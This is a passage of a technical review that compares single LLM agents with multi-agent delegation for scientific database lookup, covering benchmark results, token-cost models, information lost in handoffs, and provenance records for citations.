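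Wang and colleagues argue that the manager plans better because its context doesn't include the details of each tool call. They report that teams kept their advantage on questions that need many tools. Gemini's scores work out to 304 correct answers for the team and 283 for the single agent, but only three of the 21 additional correct answers came from questions rated hard.

A single agent given the shortest sequence of tools that would solve each question outperformed the teams. Experts who knew the answers wrote those sequences, so a real user couldn't supply them. Still, the result suggests that planning was a major bottleneck, and that better plans could help a single agent more than adding other agents would.

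The comparison doesn't control for total computation. The published step counts cover only tool calls, but a manager also calls the model to plan and delegate, so the teams may have used more. Wang and colleagues also don't describe the workers as specialists in particular sources, so their result is better evidence for separate context windows than for specialization.

*SQuAI* (Besrour, He and colleagues, 2025) used a weaker baseline, ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, which puts the retrieved papers and the instructions in a single prompt. The SQuAI system answers questions using 2.3 million papers and four agents that run in a fixed order. The first splits the question into parts, the second drafts an answer from each retrieved paper, the third judges which papers are relevant, and the fourth writes the final answer with citations.

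SQuAI's average over three scores, each between 0 and 1, was up to 0.088 higher than the baseline's. In the best case, relevance to the question rose from 0.750 to 0.883, relevant use of the evidence from 0.562 to 0.670, and faithfulness from 0.965 to 0.988. Almost all of the gain was in the two relevance scores, and faithfulness had little room to improve. In one of its two settings, SQuAI was slightly less faithful than the baseline on all three sets of questions.

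This baseline controls for having retrieved papers but not for how the system searches. SQuAI runs a separate search for each part of the question and filters the results, which a single agent could also do. The scores also don't measure whether the answers are true, because a language model judged the answers only against the question and the cited evidence.

Volkova, Bautista and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Retrieval and Synthesis*, tested their system BioSage in stages: a model alone, the same model with ordinary retrieval, and the same model with agents that plan the searches. On LitQA2, a set of questions about the full text of scientific papers, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 20.2 percent alone and 29.6 percent with the agents. That difference includes the benefit of retrieval as well as any benefit from the agents' planning.

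Volkova and colleagues had a language model generate 116 questions from papers on biology and AI. Ordinary retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions by 9.4 percentage points, while the agents raised it by only 5.0. An earlier version of the agents did worse than GPT-4o alone. The difference between ordinary retrieval and the agents is only about five questions, but the agents also did worse on other tests. Llama 3 scored 9.5 percent with ordinary retrieval and 5.3 percent with the agents on 303 difficult biology questions. The agents also reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 56.1 to 46.7 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to look up.

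### Separating planning from tool use

*TeLLAgent* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry system with two agents. One plans the work and checks the results, and the other carries out the plan with 30 tools. Sun and colleagues compared this pair with a single agent on tasks that needed one to nine sequential tool calls, with 5 to 25 tools to choose from. The pair succeeded more often at every level of difficulty.

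TeLLAgent normally uses DeepSeek-R1 for planning and DeepSeek-V3.1 for tool use, so its advantage over a single agent could come partly from combining two different models. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using a 2023 version of GPT-4 for both the single agent and TeLLAgent's two roles. TeLLAgent again did better on tasks with several steps. Because the model was the same throughout, this is good evidence that separating planning from execution helped GPT-4, although newer models plan better and may gain less.

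TeLLAgent isn't evidence for specialists, however, because its second agent still has every tool. If a single agent's main problem were having too many tools and schemas to consider, this second agent would have the same problem.

The paper mainly compares TeLLAgent with GPT-5. On twelve questions about organic solar cells, TeLLAgent scored 8.86 for factual accuracy, GPT-5 alone scored 8.08, and SciToolAgent, another agent with tools, scored 8.57. When Sun and colleagues used GPT-5 in both of TeLLAgent's roles, the results were nearly the same as with the DeepSeek models. They conclude that the architecture, equipped with efficient tools, was the key to reliability. But the comparison with GPT-5 alone changes the architecture and the tools together, so it can't separate their effects. The smaller margin over SciToolAgent is probably a better guide to what the design adds.

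Human experts found severe factual errors in GPT-5's answers to three of the twelve questions, and both language models used as judges missed them. Automatic judging is safer when there is a reference answer to compare with, as in PaperArena, where the judge model's verdicts matched people's on 98.5 percent of Gemini's answers.

AstraZeneca's drug-discovery system is much closer to a supervisor delegating to specialists. *A Demonstration of an LLM-based Multi-agent System for Drug Discovery* (Saigiridharan, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes four specialists: one designs compounds, one plans their synthesis, one analyzes data files, and one handles small tasks such as finding a compound's structure from its name. The company switched from a single agent to this design to make the system more robust and easier to extend, and to reduce token use.

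To test the system, Saigiridharan and colleagues compare the sequence of tools it chooses with a correct sequence written in advance. For example, a request for molecules similar to the drug Gleevec should go first to the specialist that finds Gleevec's structure and then to the one that designs compounds. They can also replace the tools with fixed outputs, so only the agents' decisions vary between runs.

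This method would suit a fair test well, because a single agent could answer the same questions and receive the same fixed outputs. But the paper reports no scores for either design. Saigiridharan and colleagues argue that an architecture is difficult to evaluate in isolation, since an agent's behavior depends on its tools, prompts and intended work. That is a good reason not to rank systems built for different purposes, but a weaker reason not to compare a company's old and new designs on the same tasks.

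### One agent with more data

Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, gave one agent far more data and tools. They connected Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant running Claude Opus 5.5, to Alexandria, their database of about 15 million calculations on crystals. They added models that generate structures and predict properties, tools for searching the literature, and a graph of 17.4 billion possible reactions between stable compounds. The agent could use 42 tools they provided, plus web search.

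They asked the agent for a solar-cell material that used only common, non-toxic elements, that nobody had yet tried in a cell, and that a laboratory could make. The agent then answered the same question again with fewer tools.

| | All tools | No reaction graph | Web search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 45 tool calls in 4 min 20 s | 20 tool calls in 2 min 41 s | 5 searches in about a minute |
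| Proposed material | Sr2ZnP2 | KCuZrS3 | Ba3Zr2S7 |
| Basis for the bandgap | Predicted by a property model | Estimated from similar compounds, with values recalled from memory | Conflicting values in papers |
| Basis for the synthesis plan | Computed reactions with the ingredients, the crucible and water | A 1992 paper that the agent couldn't open | A recipe for a related material |

With all its tools available, the agent predicted a bandgap of 1.63 electronvolts (eV) for its proposed material. Pires and colleagues later ran a more demanding calculation, which gave 1.50 eV for the smallest gap and 1.64 eV for the direct gap, the kind that absorbs light most readily. The agent had also rejected an earlier candidate because the reaction to make it released too little energy, so an ordered compound was unlikely to form.

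Alexandria lists bandgaps calculated by more than one method, and the agent searched with the more accurate values. Pires and colleagues write each tool's description to explain what its numbers mean and where they fail, and they report that the agent used these descriptions to decide how far to trust a prediction. A specialist agent's instructions could include the same warnings, but in this case a single agent managed with the tool descriptions alone.

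Pires and colleagues credit access to the data more than the tools themselves. The three runs support this view, because the quality of the evidence changed a great deal while the model and the loop stayed the same. But each answer comes from a single run, and they describe the runs as examples rather than statistics. Disabling the reaction graph also removed their written procedures, rules of thumb and table of facts about compounds, so the runs don't show how much the graph itself contributed.

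The agent's judgment wasn't always right either. When Pires and colleagues asked for a material that was stable in air and had a bandgap of about 1.3 to 1.6 eV, it chose one whose bandgap it could only estimate as between 1.0 and 1.6 eV. It recommended a more accurate calculation before any experiment. That calculation gave 0.98 eV, too small for a solar cell, and showed that the agent's backup was the better candidate.

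Pires and colleagues didn't build a version with a supervisor and specialists, so a delegating system with the same resources might still do better. But if a single agent can combine 42 tools within a few minutes, the claim that one agent can't handle many tools is much less convincing for current models than for those in LLaMP.

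## Computation, context and losses between agents

Comparisons of single agents and teams on scientific tasks rarely control for computation, so a team may do better simply because it uses more. Studies of general-knowledge questions, web research and programming distinguish the effects of computation, separate contexts and handoffs more clearly, but only some of their results apply to database lookup.

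### The same budget for thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model spends on intermediate reasoning before it answers. They used two sets of multi-hop questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose answers require linking several facts. They tested four models from three families (Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5) and five kinds of team:

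- **Sequential.** A planner splits the question into ordered steps, workers take the steps in turn, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- **Parallel subtasks.** Workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Parallel roles.** Two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all receive the whole question.
- **Debate.** Two agents answer independently and then criticize each other.
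- **Ensemble.** Several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
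| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

A limit of 100 tokens is too small for any useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens the single agent led the best team by 3 percentage points, but at 10,000 it led three of the teams by less than one point. The sequential team, which passes results from worker to worker, never caught up.

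In one of the exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of 5,000 tokens scored 0.470 on MuSiQue as a debating team and 0.419 as a single agent. Prompting the single agent to consider ambiguities before answering raised its score to 0.455, which closed most of the gap.

The single agents did better without reasoning more. Agents could use fewer tokens than the limit, and on MuSiQue with 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about half as much visible reasoning alone as it did in the sequential team.

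None of these systems had tools, so a team couldn't gain by finding something that the single agent had missed. The results therefore apply to the reasoning around a lookup, such as planning the work and combining the reports, and provide little evidence about the lookup itself.

### A message can't hold more than its source

Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much C reduces the uncertainty about Y. If the messages depend only on C, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

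I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Summarizing or rewriting a text can't add information about the answer, so the lowest error rate achievable from the context C is no higher than the lowest achievable from the messages M. Tran and Kiela prove this by noting that a single agent with C could write the same messages itself and use the team's own rule to turn them into an answer. It would then make exactly the same errors as the team, and it could use a better method if one exists.

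This argument makes two assumptions that matter for database lookup. The first is that the messages depend only on C, the context the single agent already has. A specialist's report also depends on the records it fetched, and if the single agent would never have sent that query, the record isn't in C and the inequality doesn't apply. Once the record is in C, the inequality does apply, because a supervisor that reads a report can't, even in principle, learn more about the record than an agent that reads the record itself.

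The other assumption is that the agent uses its context perfectly. Real models overlook information, especially in long contexts. Tran and Kiela therefore distinguish the context C from the degraded version that a model effectively uses. A good message can contain more information about the answer than the degraded context does, so a team may outperform a single agent when degradation is severe.

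They tested this by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B. The sequential team did better when they masked 70 percent of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the single agent did better at 30 percent. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent did better throughout. This last test most resembles a context window crowded with intact but irrelevant records from other databases, although a database response can run to thousands of tokens, far more than a few sentences.

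### Six teams with the same tools

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent in a shared framework called BenchAgent. All seven systems used GPT-4.1, the same tools and the same scoring. The main test had 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks, and every system answered them three times. The researchers recorded the total number of tokens but didn't fix it. They also ran each system once on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching the web and reading files.

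| System | Accuracy, ten benchmarks | Tokens per question | Accuracy, GAIA | Tokens per GAIA task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 24,000 | 37.6% | 460,000 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 | 36.4% | 1,574,000 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 | 38.2% | 1,887,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 | 37.0% | 415,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 9,000 | 46.7% | 332,000 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 8,000 | 39.4% | 469,000 |
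| AutoGen | 67.9% | 12,000 | 35.8% | 383,000 |

Five of the six agent teams did worse than the single agent on the ten benchmarks. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and was still less accurate, so extra computation doesn't reliably improve accuracy. EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts while it runs, gained 3 points, but about two thirds of that gain came from a single set of reasoning problems.

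Jarvis most resembles delegation because a controller plans the tasks, assigns each one to an executor and writes the answer from the results. It did 7 points worse than the single agent on the ten benchmarks, but nine of those allowed no tool except Python. On HotpotQA, the only one with search, it scored slightly higher than the single agent (64.4 against 63.1 percent). On GAIA it solved 77 tasks to the single agent's 62, with 28 percent fewer tokens. Jarvis therefore did better than the single agent where there was a lot to look up, which is encouraging for delegation, but the GAIA result comes from one run, and both EvoAgent and LLM-Debate beat Jarvis on HotpotQA.

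### Wide searches

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain, in *InfoSeeker*. They tested their system on the English part of WideSearch, whose tasks ask for a complete table, such as every three-star restaurant in Paris with its cuisine and address. A host agent plans the steps, managers split each step into separate searches, and workers run them in parallel. The host sees only its own requests and the managers' short results.

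With the same tools, GPT-5.1 working alone got 6.00 percent of the tables entirely right, and InfoSeeker got 12.50 percent. On individual cells, a score combining completeness and accuracy rose from 35.7 with GPT-5.1 alone to 75.2 with InfoSeeker. A stronger model can't explain the gain, because InfoSeeker used GPT-5.1 only for its host and managers. Its workers, which used over 80 percent of the tokens, ran the weaker GPT-5-mini.

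InfoSeeker's gain over a single agent might come partly from doing more work, since its workers made about 140 tool calls per task and Lee and colleagues didn't give the single agent a matching budget. Their single agent also looks weak. In the results they list for other systems, OpenAI's older o3 scored 60.0 on individual cells alone and only 64.3 in a different multi-agent framework, while its share of perfect tables rose from 7.0 to 7.5 percent. The benefit of dividing the work could therefore be much smaller than the gain in InfoSeeker's own comparison, unless its hierarchy is far better than the other framework.

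The gain in speed is less doubtful. On a sample of 20 tasks, the average time fell from 911 seconds with one worker to 162 seconds with 17.

A chemist who wants the properties of 200 compounds from scattered papers has a similar problem, because each compound needs a separate search. But if the values are all in one database, a single query may return all 200 rows, so there is no work to divide among agents.

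### Small models with a thinking supervisor

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of small Qwen3 models in which a supervisor could delegate to specialists for web search, code and files. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the single agent or the supervisor reasoned before acting. AIME is a mathematics competition, and 8B means 8 billion parameters.

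| System | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B single agent with tools | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| 8B team | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 |
| 8B team without its shared memory | 21.8 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 18.0 |
| 32B single agent with tools | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |

The 8B team was competitive with a single agent four times its size, but the specialists probably contributed little to this result. With a thinking supervisor, the team made no tool calls on AIME and only five on GPQA's 198 questions. The team also had a shared memory, a compact record of the plan, earlier steps and results, which the single agents lacked. Without this memory, the team lost all of its advantage over the 8B single agent on AIME and most of it on GPQA.

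GAIA and MuSiQue required searching, and on each the full team beat the 8B single agent by only two questions. Removing the shared memory raised the team's MuSiQue score to 18.0 percent, or 10 more correct answers than the single agent. That lead could come from delegating searches, but with 200 questions it could also be luck.

Access to tools sometimes reduced accuracy. When the 8B single agent answered without thinking first, tools cut its GPQA score from 44.9 to 39.9 percent, a difference of ten questions. Żywot and colleagues attribute this to retrieved material overriding correct recall. In one of their examples, a search returned the wrong value for an identifier the model had known, and the system used that value in a calculation. In other cases, a search found nothing and the model gave up on an answer it could have recalled. A curated database is less likely than a web search to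 mislead a model, but a rule that always prefers retrieved values would still let a wrong value override correct recall.

With a thinking 8B supervisor, the size of the specialists hardly affected the team's score on GAIA, which was 23.0 percent with 1.7B specialists and 23.6 percent with 32B ones. These specialists had an easy job, however, since each received a short task and replied once, whereas a database specialist may have to learn a schema and repair failed queries.

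### When separate contexts pay

A single agent usually rereads its whole history before every step. Żywot and colleagues explain that its prompt then grows in proportion to the number of tool calls, and the total text it reads grows with the square of that number. Delegation can reduce this total because each specialist rereads only its own history.

A simple model shows when it does. Suppose a task needs n tool calls, each of which adds r tokens to the history. Every agent has s tokens of instructions. A delegating system has k specialists, which each make n/k of the calls and return a report, and each exchange with a specialist adds q tokens to the supervisor's history. Every agent also runs once more at the end to write its answer or report. The single agent then reads

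(n + 1)s + r·n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total, and the delegating system reads

(n + 2k + 1)s + r·n(n/k + 1)/2 + q·k(k + 1)/2

Delegation reads less text when

r·n(n − n/k)/2 > 2ks + q·k(k + 1)/2

The left side is the rereading that separate contexts avoid. The right side is the cost of extra instructions and reports.

For example, suppose a system has three specialists, with 3,000 tokens of instructions per agent, 2,000 tokens per tool call and 300 per report. If a task needs 12 calls, a single agent reads 195,000 tokens and the delegating system reads 118,800. If it needs three calls, one to each database, the single agent reads 24,000 and the delegating system 37,800. Separate contexts therefore reduce the tokens read when each specialist has several long results to work through, but increase them for single lookups. This is consistent with Dingent using more tokens on simple questions.

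In the model, all instructions are equally long, but a single agent that holds every schema needs longer ones, which favors delegation. Two other factors favor a single agent: many providers charge less for text that a language model has already processed, and a single agent can shorten its own history. When the 8B models reasoned before acting, the single agent used 19,500 tokens per question and the teams used 9,100 to 11,700. But the teams' saving came largely from the shared memory, which a single agent could also keep.

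Saving text is only worthwhile if the answers stay accurate. Let a be the chance that a single agent uses a retrieved value correctly in its crowded context, b the chance that a specialist does so in a smaller one, and h the chance that the value survives the handoff. Delegation gives more accurate answers when

b·h > a

If a crowded context lowers the chance that an agent uses a value correctly from 95 to 90 percent, the handoff must preserve the value at least 94.7 percent of the time for delegation to be as accurate.

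A crowded context harms performance more on some tasks than on others. Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, compared agents that reread their full history with agents that carried a compact summary and could recover old evidence. On 150 software repairs with a DeepSeek model, agents succeeded 68.0 percent of the time with the full history and 86.9 percent with the summary, which used about an eighth of the tokens. On 200 tasks involving everyday apps, the difference was only 2.5 points. The software repairs took about 1.7 million tokens each with the full history, so a dozen database queries would probably harm performance much less. The agents worked alone, so delegation isn't the only way to avoid a crowded context.

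Separate contexts fail if one part of the work is too large for a single context. Lee and colleagues describe an InfoSeeker task that asked for a table of several hundred AMD processors. One search brought in whole tables and produced a request of 299,751 tokens, above the model's limit of 272,000. The system returned a sample of about 18 rows instead of the full table.

### Details that don't survive the handoff

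The third premise of the case for delegation is that the specialist's findings reach the final answer intact. Details can also be lost earlier, between the supervisor's request and the specialist's query, as in LLaMP's silicon and oxygen run. On real tasks it is usually hard to tell whether an agent lost a detail or never had it.

In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a model must build an AI agent for a business. In the paper's own setup, a supervisor gathers the requirements and a coding agent writes the program. The coding agent sees only what the supervisor writes in two free-text fields. For three of the seven tasks, the finished program must read attached files from a field named exactly "file_data". The supervisor's instructions include this name, so Srivastava and colleagues could check whether it appeared in the supervisor's requests and in the code.

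The supervisor failed to pass on the field name in 29 of 292 builds, so the resulting programs couldn't read their attachments. This is 10 percent of all builds, but 23 percent of the 126 that involved attachments. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 told the coding agent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The coding agent guessed three wrong field names, and the program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

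The strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost the name in 18 builds with attachments. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it four times each, and the weakest model lost it eight times. When Srivastava and colleagues ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in coding tools where the same agent read the specification and wrote the code, none of the programs failed to read attachments.

The wording of the task also affected losses. Of the 29 losses, 24 were in a single task whose specification had no section on input format. In another task, the specification included an instruction for the builder to decode "file_data", and the name was lost in only one of 42 builds.

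A similar failure is likely in database lookup, where a material ID or the name of a reference genome is also an exact string that a supervisor may leave out when it paraphrases its request. The 10 percent rate is a lower bound for this system, because Srivastava and colleagues couldn't measure other kinds of lost context. But it doesn't predict the rate for a lookup system, where requests are usually much shorter than the description of a whole program.

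Teams also lose correct answers on the way back. Tran and Kiela examined 124 MuSiQue questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly alone but wrongly in the sequential team. In 23 of them, the team had written the correct answer in its reasoning and then dropped it. The single agent did this less often, dropping the correct answer in nine of the 72 questions that only the team got right. Fu and colleagues found the same problem in one ChatEval run on arithmetic questions. Between the first expert's answer and the final output, 36 answers changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right.

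### Handing over unfinished work

A specialist may also have to report before it has worked out what its results mean. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small text-based worlds, each with hidden rules that an agent must discover by trying things. Each attempt, or life, earns from zero to five marks. Liu compared a single agent that plays eight lives and remembers everything with a chain of eight agents that each play one life and leave the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. A note of that length can hold all of a world's rules, and agents that received a full statement of the rules nearly always did well.

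All six models did worse in the chain, by 0.26 to 0.67 marks on average over the last four lives. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had on its fourth life.

Liu then separated three possible causes. In one version, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, to test whether changing agents does harm. In another, each agent still received only a short note, but the note's writer could read the complete record. This table shows how many marks each model lost to each cause in the ten worlds where it lost most.

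| Model | Writing each note from the previous note | Shortening the record once | Changing agents | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 2.03 |

Changing agents did no clear harm. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from summarizing summaries, and letting the writer read the full record recovered 82 and 70 percent of the loss. These figures come from the worlds where each model did worst, so the losses are larger than usual. Over all 56 worlds, the same change recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost.

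Liu's explanation is that a note holds only what its writer has already understood. A rule that takes several lives to discover starts as scattered observations. The writer doesn't know which of them matter and leaves them out, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. Instructing agents to keep a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open ideas made almost no difference. A longer note helped because it had room for raw observations.

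The chain lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) in worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two lives. Most database lookups are also easy, and a specialist that finds the right record is in a similar position. Unresolved searches are harder. For example, a specialist may find three genes with similar names and be unable to tell which one the user means. If it reports only its best guess, the supervisor won't know about the other candidates.

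The risk grows with each additional handoff, as in AISAC, where one planner can delegate to another. In Liu's chains, when one note stated a fact correctly, the next note also did so about 88 percent of the time. At that rate, 77 percent of facts would still be correct after two handoffs. When a note contained a wrong statement, the next note repeated it about half the time or more and corrected it in only 16 to 20 percent of cases. Database reports don't have to fit into 300 characters, so they should preserve more.

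### Keeping the evidence within reach

To reduce these losses, Srivastava and colleagues recommend giving the specification to the coding agent as a file, so that no model has to retype it. In a lookup system, software could likewise copy identifiers, values and units from the database response into the report. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the context window, where whoever writes the next summary can read it. This takes up storage but no space in the other agents' context windows.

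A supervisor that had to read every record would lose the benefit of separate contexts. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by attaching links to the summary. Their agent keeps a short list of facts, hypotheses and tasks, and each entry can carry the number of the step that produced its evidence. Ordinary software archives the action and result of every step. For example, the agent might inspect a system at step 6 and conclude that one setting causes a failure. It changes the setting and marks the task as finished, and the details of step 6 leave its context. If the failure returns at step 24, the software puts the original observation back into the prompt, and the agent can reconsider its diagnosis.

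Zheng and colleagues compared ways for the software to choose which old evidence to bring back. They kept the model, the summary and the maximum amount of evidence the same, and ran each version three times on the 150 software repairs.

| Evidence that the software brings back | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The most recent steps | 80.9% |
| Steps that share words with the current summary | 83.3% |
| Steps linked to current facts and unfinished tasks | 80.0% |
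| The same links, plus those of finished tasks when something goes wrong | 86.9% |

Links alone were no better than keeping the most recent steps. The gain came from reopening the evidence for conclusions the agent had treated as settled. The difference was statistically significant in all three runs, and the last two versions used almost the same number of tokens.

The test involved one agent working over a long period, but the same method could connect a supervisor to its specialists. A gene specialist might report that QZT4, the invented gene, is on chromosome 7 and link to the stored database response. If a literature specialist later reports chromosome 11, the supervisor can open both sources and might find that the paper describes the mouse version of the gene. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their software keeps evidence findable but doesn't check whether it supports the conclusion,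 so a link doesn't prove that a report is right.

InfoSeeker uses a looser form of this. The instructions for its search manager require a list of web addresses for every important item, with a note on what each page confirms. But a model writes this list, so it can contain mistakes that links created by software would avoid.

Reports can also include some of the evidence itself. In POrchestra, which Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, a specialist can pause and send the supervisor its progress, a request and the tool outputs that justify the request. The supervisor can then change the task or supply more context, and the specialist continues with its memory intact. A gene specialist, for example, could pause to ask which of three similar names the user meant. With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, POrchestra solved 78.2 percent of GAIA tasks, compared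 with 75.2 percent for the better of two single agents. On GAIA2, where tasks change while the agent is working, it solved 53.9 percent, compared with 46.9 percent for the better single agent, and the earlier delegating systems tested all did worse than that single agent.

Asking for revisions is less useful when the supervisor has no good way to check the work. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared teams of agents that wrote reports on 43 laptops from product listings and customer reviews. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could send work back and one from a team whose manager could only comment. The power to demand revisions increased token use by 51.5 percent and made the reports slightly less clear and less useful, partly because the writers hedged more. It didn't change the accuracy of the technical specifications,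 which was close to the maximum in both kinds of team, so the experiment couldn't show whether a manager would catch factual errors if there were more of them.

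## What a provenance record must contain

The fourth premise in the case for delegation is that the system can trace each statement to its source and withhold any it can't trace. Tracing depends on provenance, a record of where a statement or value came from and what people or programs did to it. In practice, "provenance" can mean anything from a link at the end of a sentence to a file that lets a program recompute a value.

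### Four levels of provenance

1. **The citation exists.** Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a procedure for making LiFePO4, a common battery material, with a reference. It gave a procedure and cited a real paper, but the paper contained nothing about making LiFePO4.
2. **The cited source supports the claim.** LLaMP's synthesis specialist instead fetched recipes that software had extracted from papers, each with the paper's DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). If the extraction was right, the paper supports the answer. But a DOI identifies a whole paper, and the user still has to find the paragraph.
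3. **The record identifies the exact passage or database entry.** A laboratory might link a coating's thickness to the exact file from the instrument that scanned the surface. The thickness is the difference in height between two areas that someone picks on the scan. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, found that different choices gave anything from 230 to 770 nanometers, so the file alone isn't enough to get the same number again.
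4. **Anyone can replay every step from the source to the stated value.** For the coating, the record would also hold the coordinates of both areas and the version of the program that read the file. A program could then recompute the thickness and compare it with the stored one.

Some citations don't even reach the first level. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that estimated there were about 146,000 hallucinated citations in 2025 preprints and journal articles.

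The levels usually build on one another, but a record can meet the fourth level, where a reader can replay every step, without meeting the second, where the source supports the answer. For example, an agent miscopied the chromosome of QZT4, an invented gene, as 17. A reader replayed every step from the agent's log and found that the source didn't support the answer.

### The record of one delegated lookup

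The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains a widely adopted vocabulary for provenance called PROV. As *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains, it has three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is a person or program responsible for an activity. PROV also names the relations between them, such as an activity using one entity and generating another.

This table applies the vocabulary to one lookup of QZT4's position. All the details are invented. The last column shows what information the supervisor has if the specialist replies only with the sentence "QZT4 is on chromosome 7, about 55.0 million bases along, according to the gene database."

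| Field | PROV class | Full record | After a prose report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Entity | "Where is the human gene QZT4?" | Kept |
| Specialist | Agent | Gene specialist, with its model and the version of its instructions | Name only |
| Query | Activity | Search with gene = QZT4 and species = Homo sapiens, on 1 December 2026 | Lost |
| Database version | Entity | Release 118 | Lost |
| Returned record | Entity | Record 20417: chromosome 7, start 55,019,204, reference genome GRCh38 | Chromosome and rounded position only |
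| Transformation | Activity | Start position rounded to the nearest 100,000 bases | Lost |
| Final sentence | Entity | "QZT4 is on chromosome 7, about 55.0 million bases along in GRCh38." | Kept, without the genome |

The prose report can support a second-level citation at best. The supervisor can name the database but not the record, and it could only guess at the other missing fields because it never had them.

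The specialist's log of tool calls usually still contains the missing fields, so a link to the log entry would keep them available. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) shows how precise the link can be. Each piece of text in an agent's history gets an address made up of an event number, the path to a field within that event, and a range of characters. In a test on 2,000 questions about past runs, splitting the history at the boundaries of tool requests and outputs, instead of into 512-token windows, raised the share of questions for which all the necessary evidence fitted into 2,048 tokens by 19 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from leaving out ordinary messages, which never contained the evidence in this test.

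A provenance record must include the database version, which is easy to overlook. The Materials Project entry whose bandgap changed from 6.14 electronvolts to zero kept the same ID, so an answer that had faithfully reported 6.14 and cited only the ID would later look fabricated. With a version number, readers can check the original value if the database keeps its old releases. Otherwise, the system has to store a copy of the returned record.

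Rerunning a language model may give a different result, so replay can't reliably reproduce the supervisor's decision to call the gene specialist. The system can only record that decision when it happens. A program can rerun the query and the rounding because they are ordinary computation.

### Recording which source supports which claim

PROV can represent every step of a lookup without showing why anyone should believe the final sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of both PROV and ordinary agent logs. A log may list 40 retrieved papers and a finished report without showing which paper supports which sentence.

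They propose a graph with three kinds of node. A source node holds a link, an excerpt and a time. A reasoning node holds an inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it. A claim node holds a statement and its place in the report. The connections between nodes have types too: supports, contradicts, refines or prerequisite. Each "supports" connection carries a strength v between 0 and 1. Four measures then describe how easy the report is to audit:

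- **Coverage** is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- **Soundness** is the share of cited claim–source pairs in which the source really supports the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

Soundness, for example, is

PSnd = (1/|P|) · Σ 1[v(c, s) > τ]

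where P is the set of pairs in which claim c cites source s, and τ is a threshold that depends on the field. Suppose a report makes ten claims, eight of which have complete paths, and contains 12 claim–source pairs, nine of them above the threshold. Its coverage is 0.80 and its soundness 0.75. If its sources conflict on four points and it mentions one, its contradiction transparency is 0.25.

This is a proposal, and Rasheed and colleagues illustrate it with a worked example instead of testing a working system.

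A model writes the reasoning nodes, and any of them may be a justification it made up afterwards. A simple database lookup needs few reasoning nodes because the path from record to sentence is short and a program can log most of it.

### How often citations support their claims

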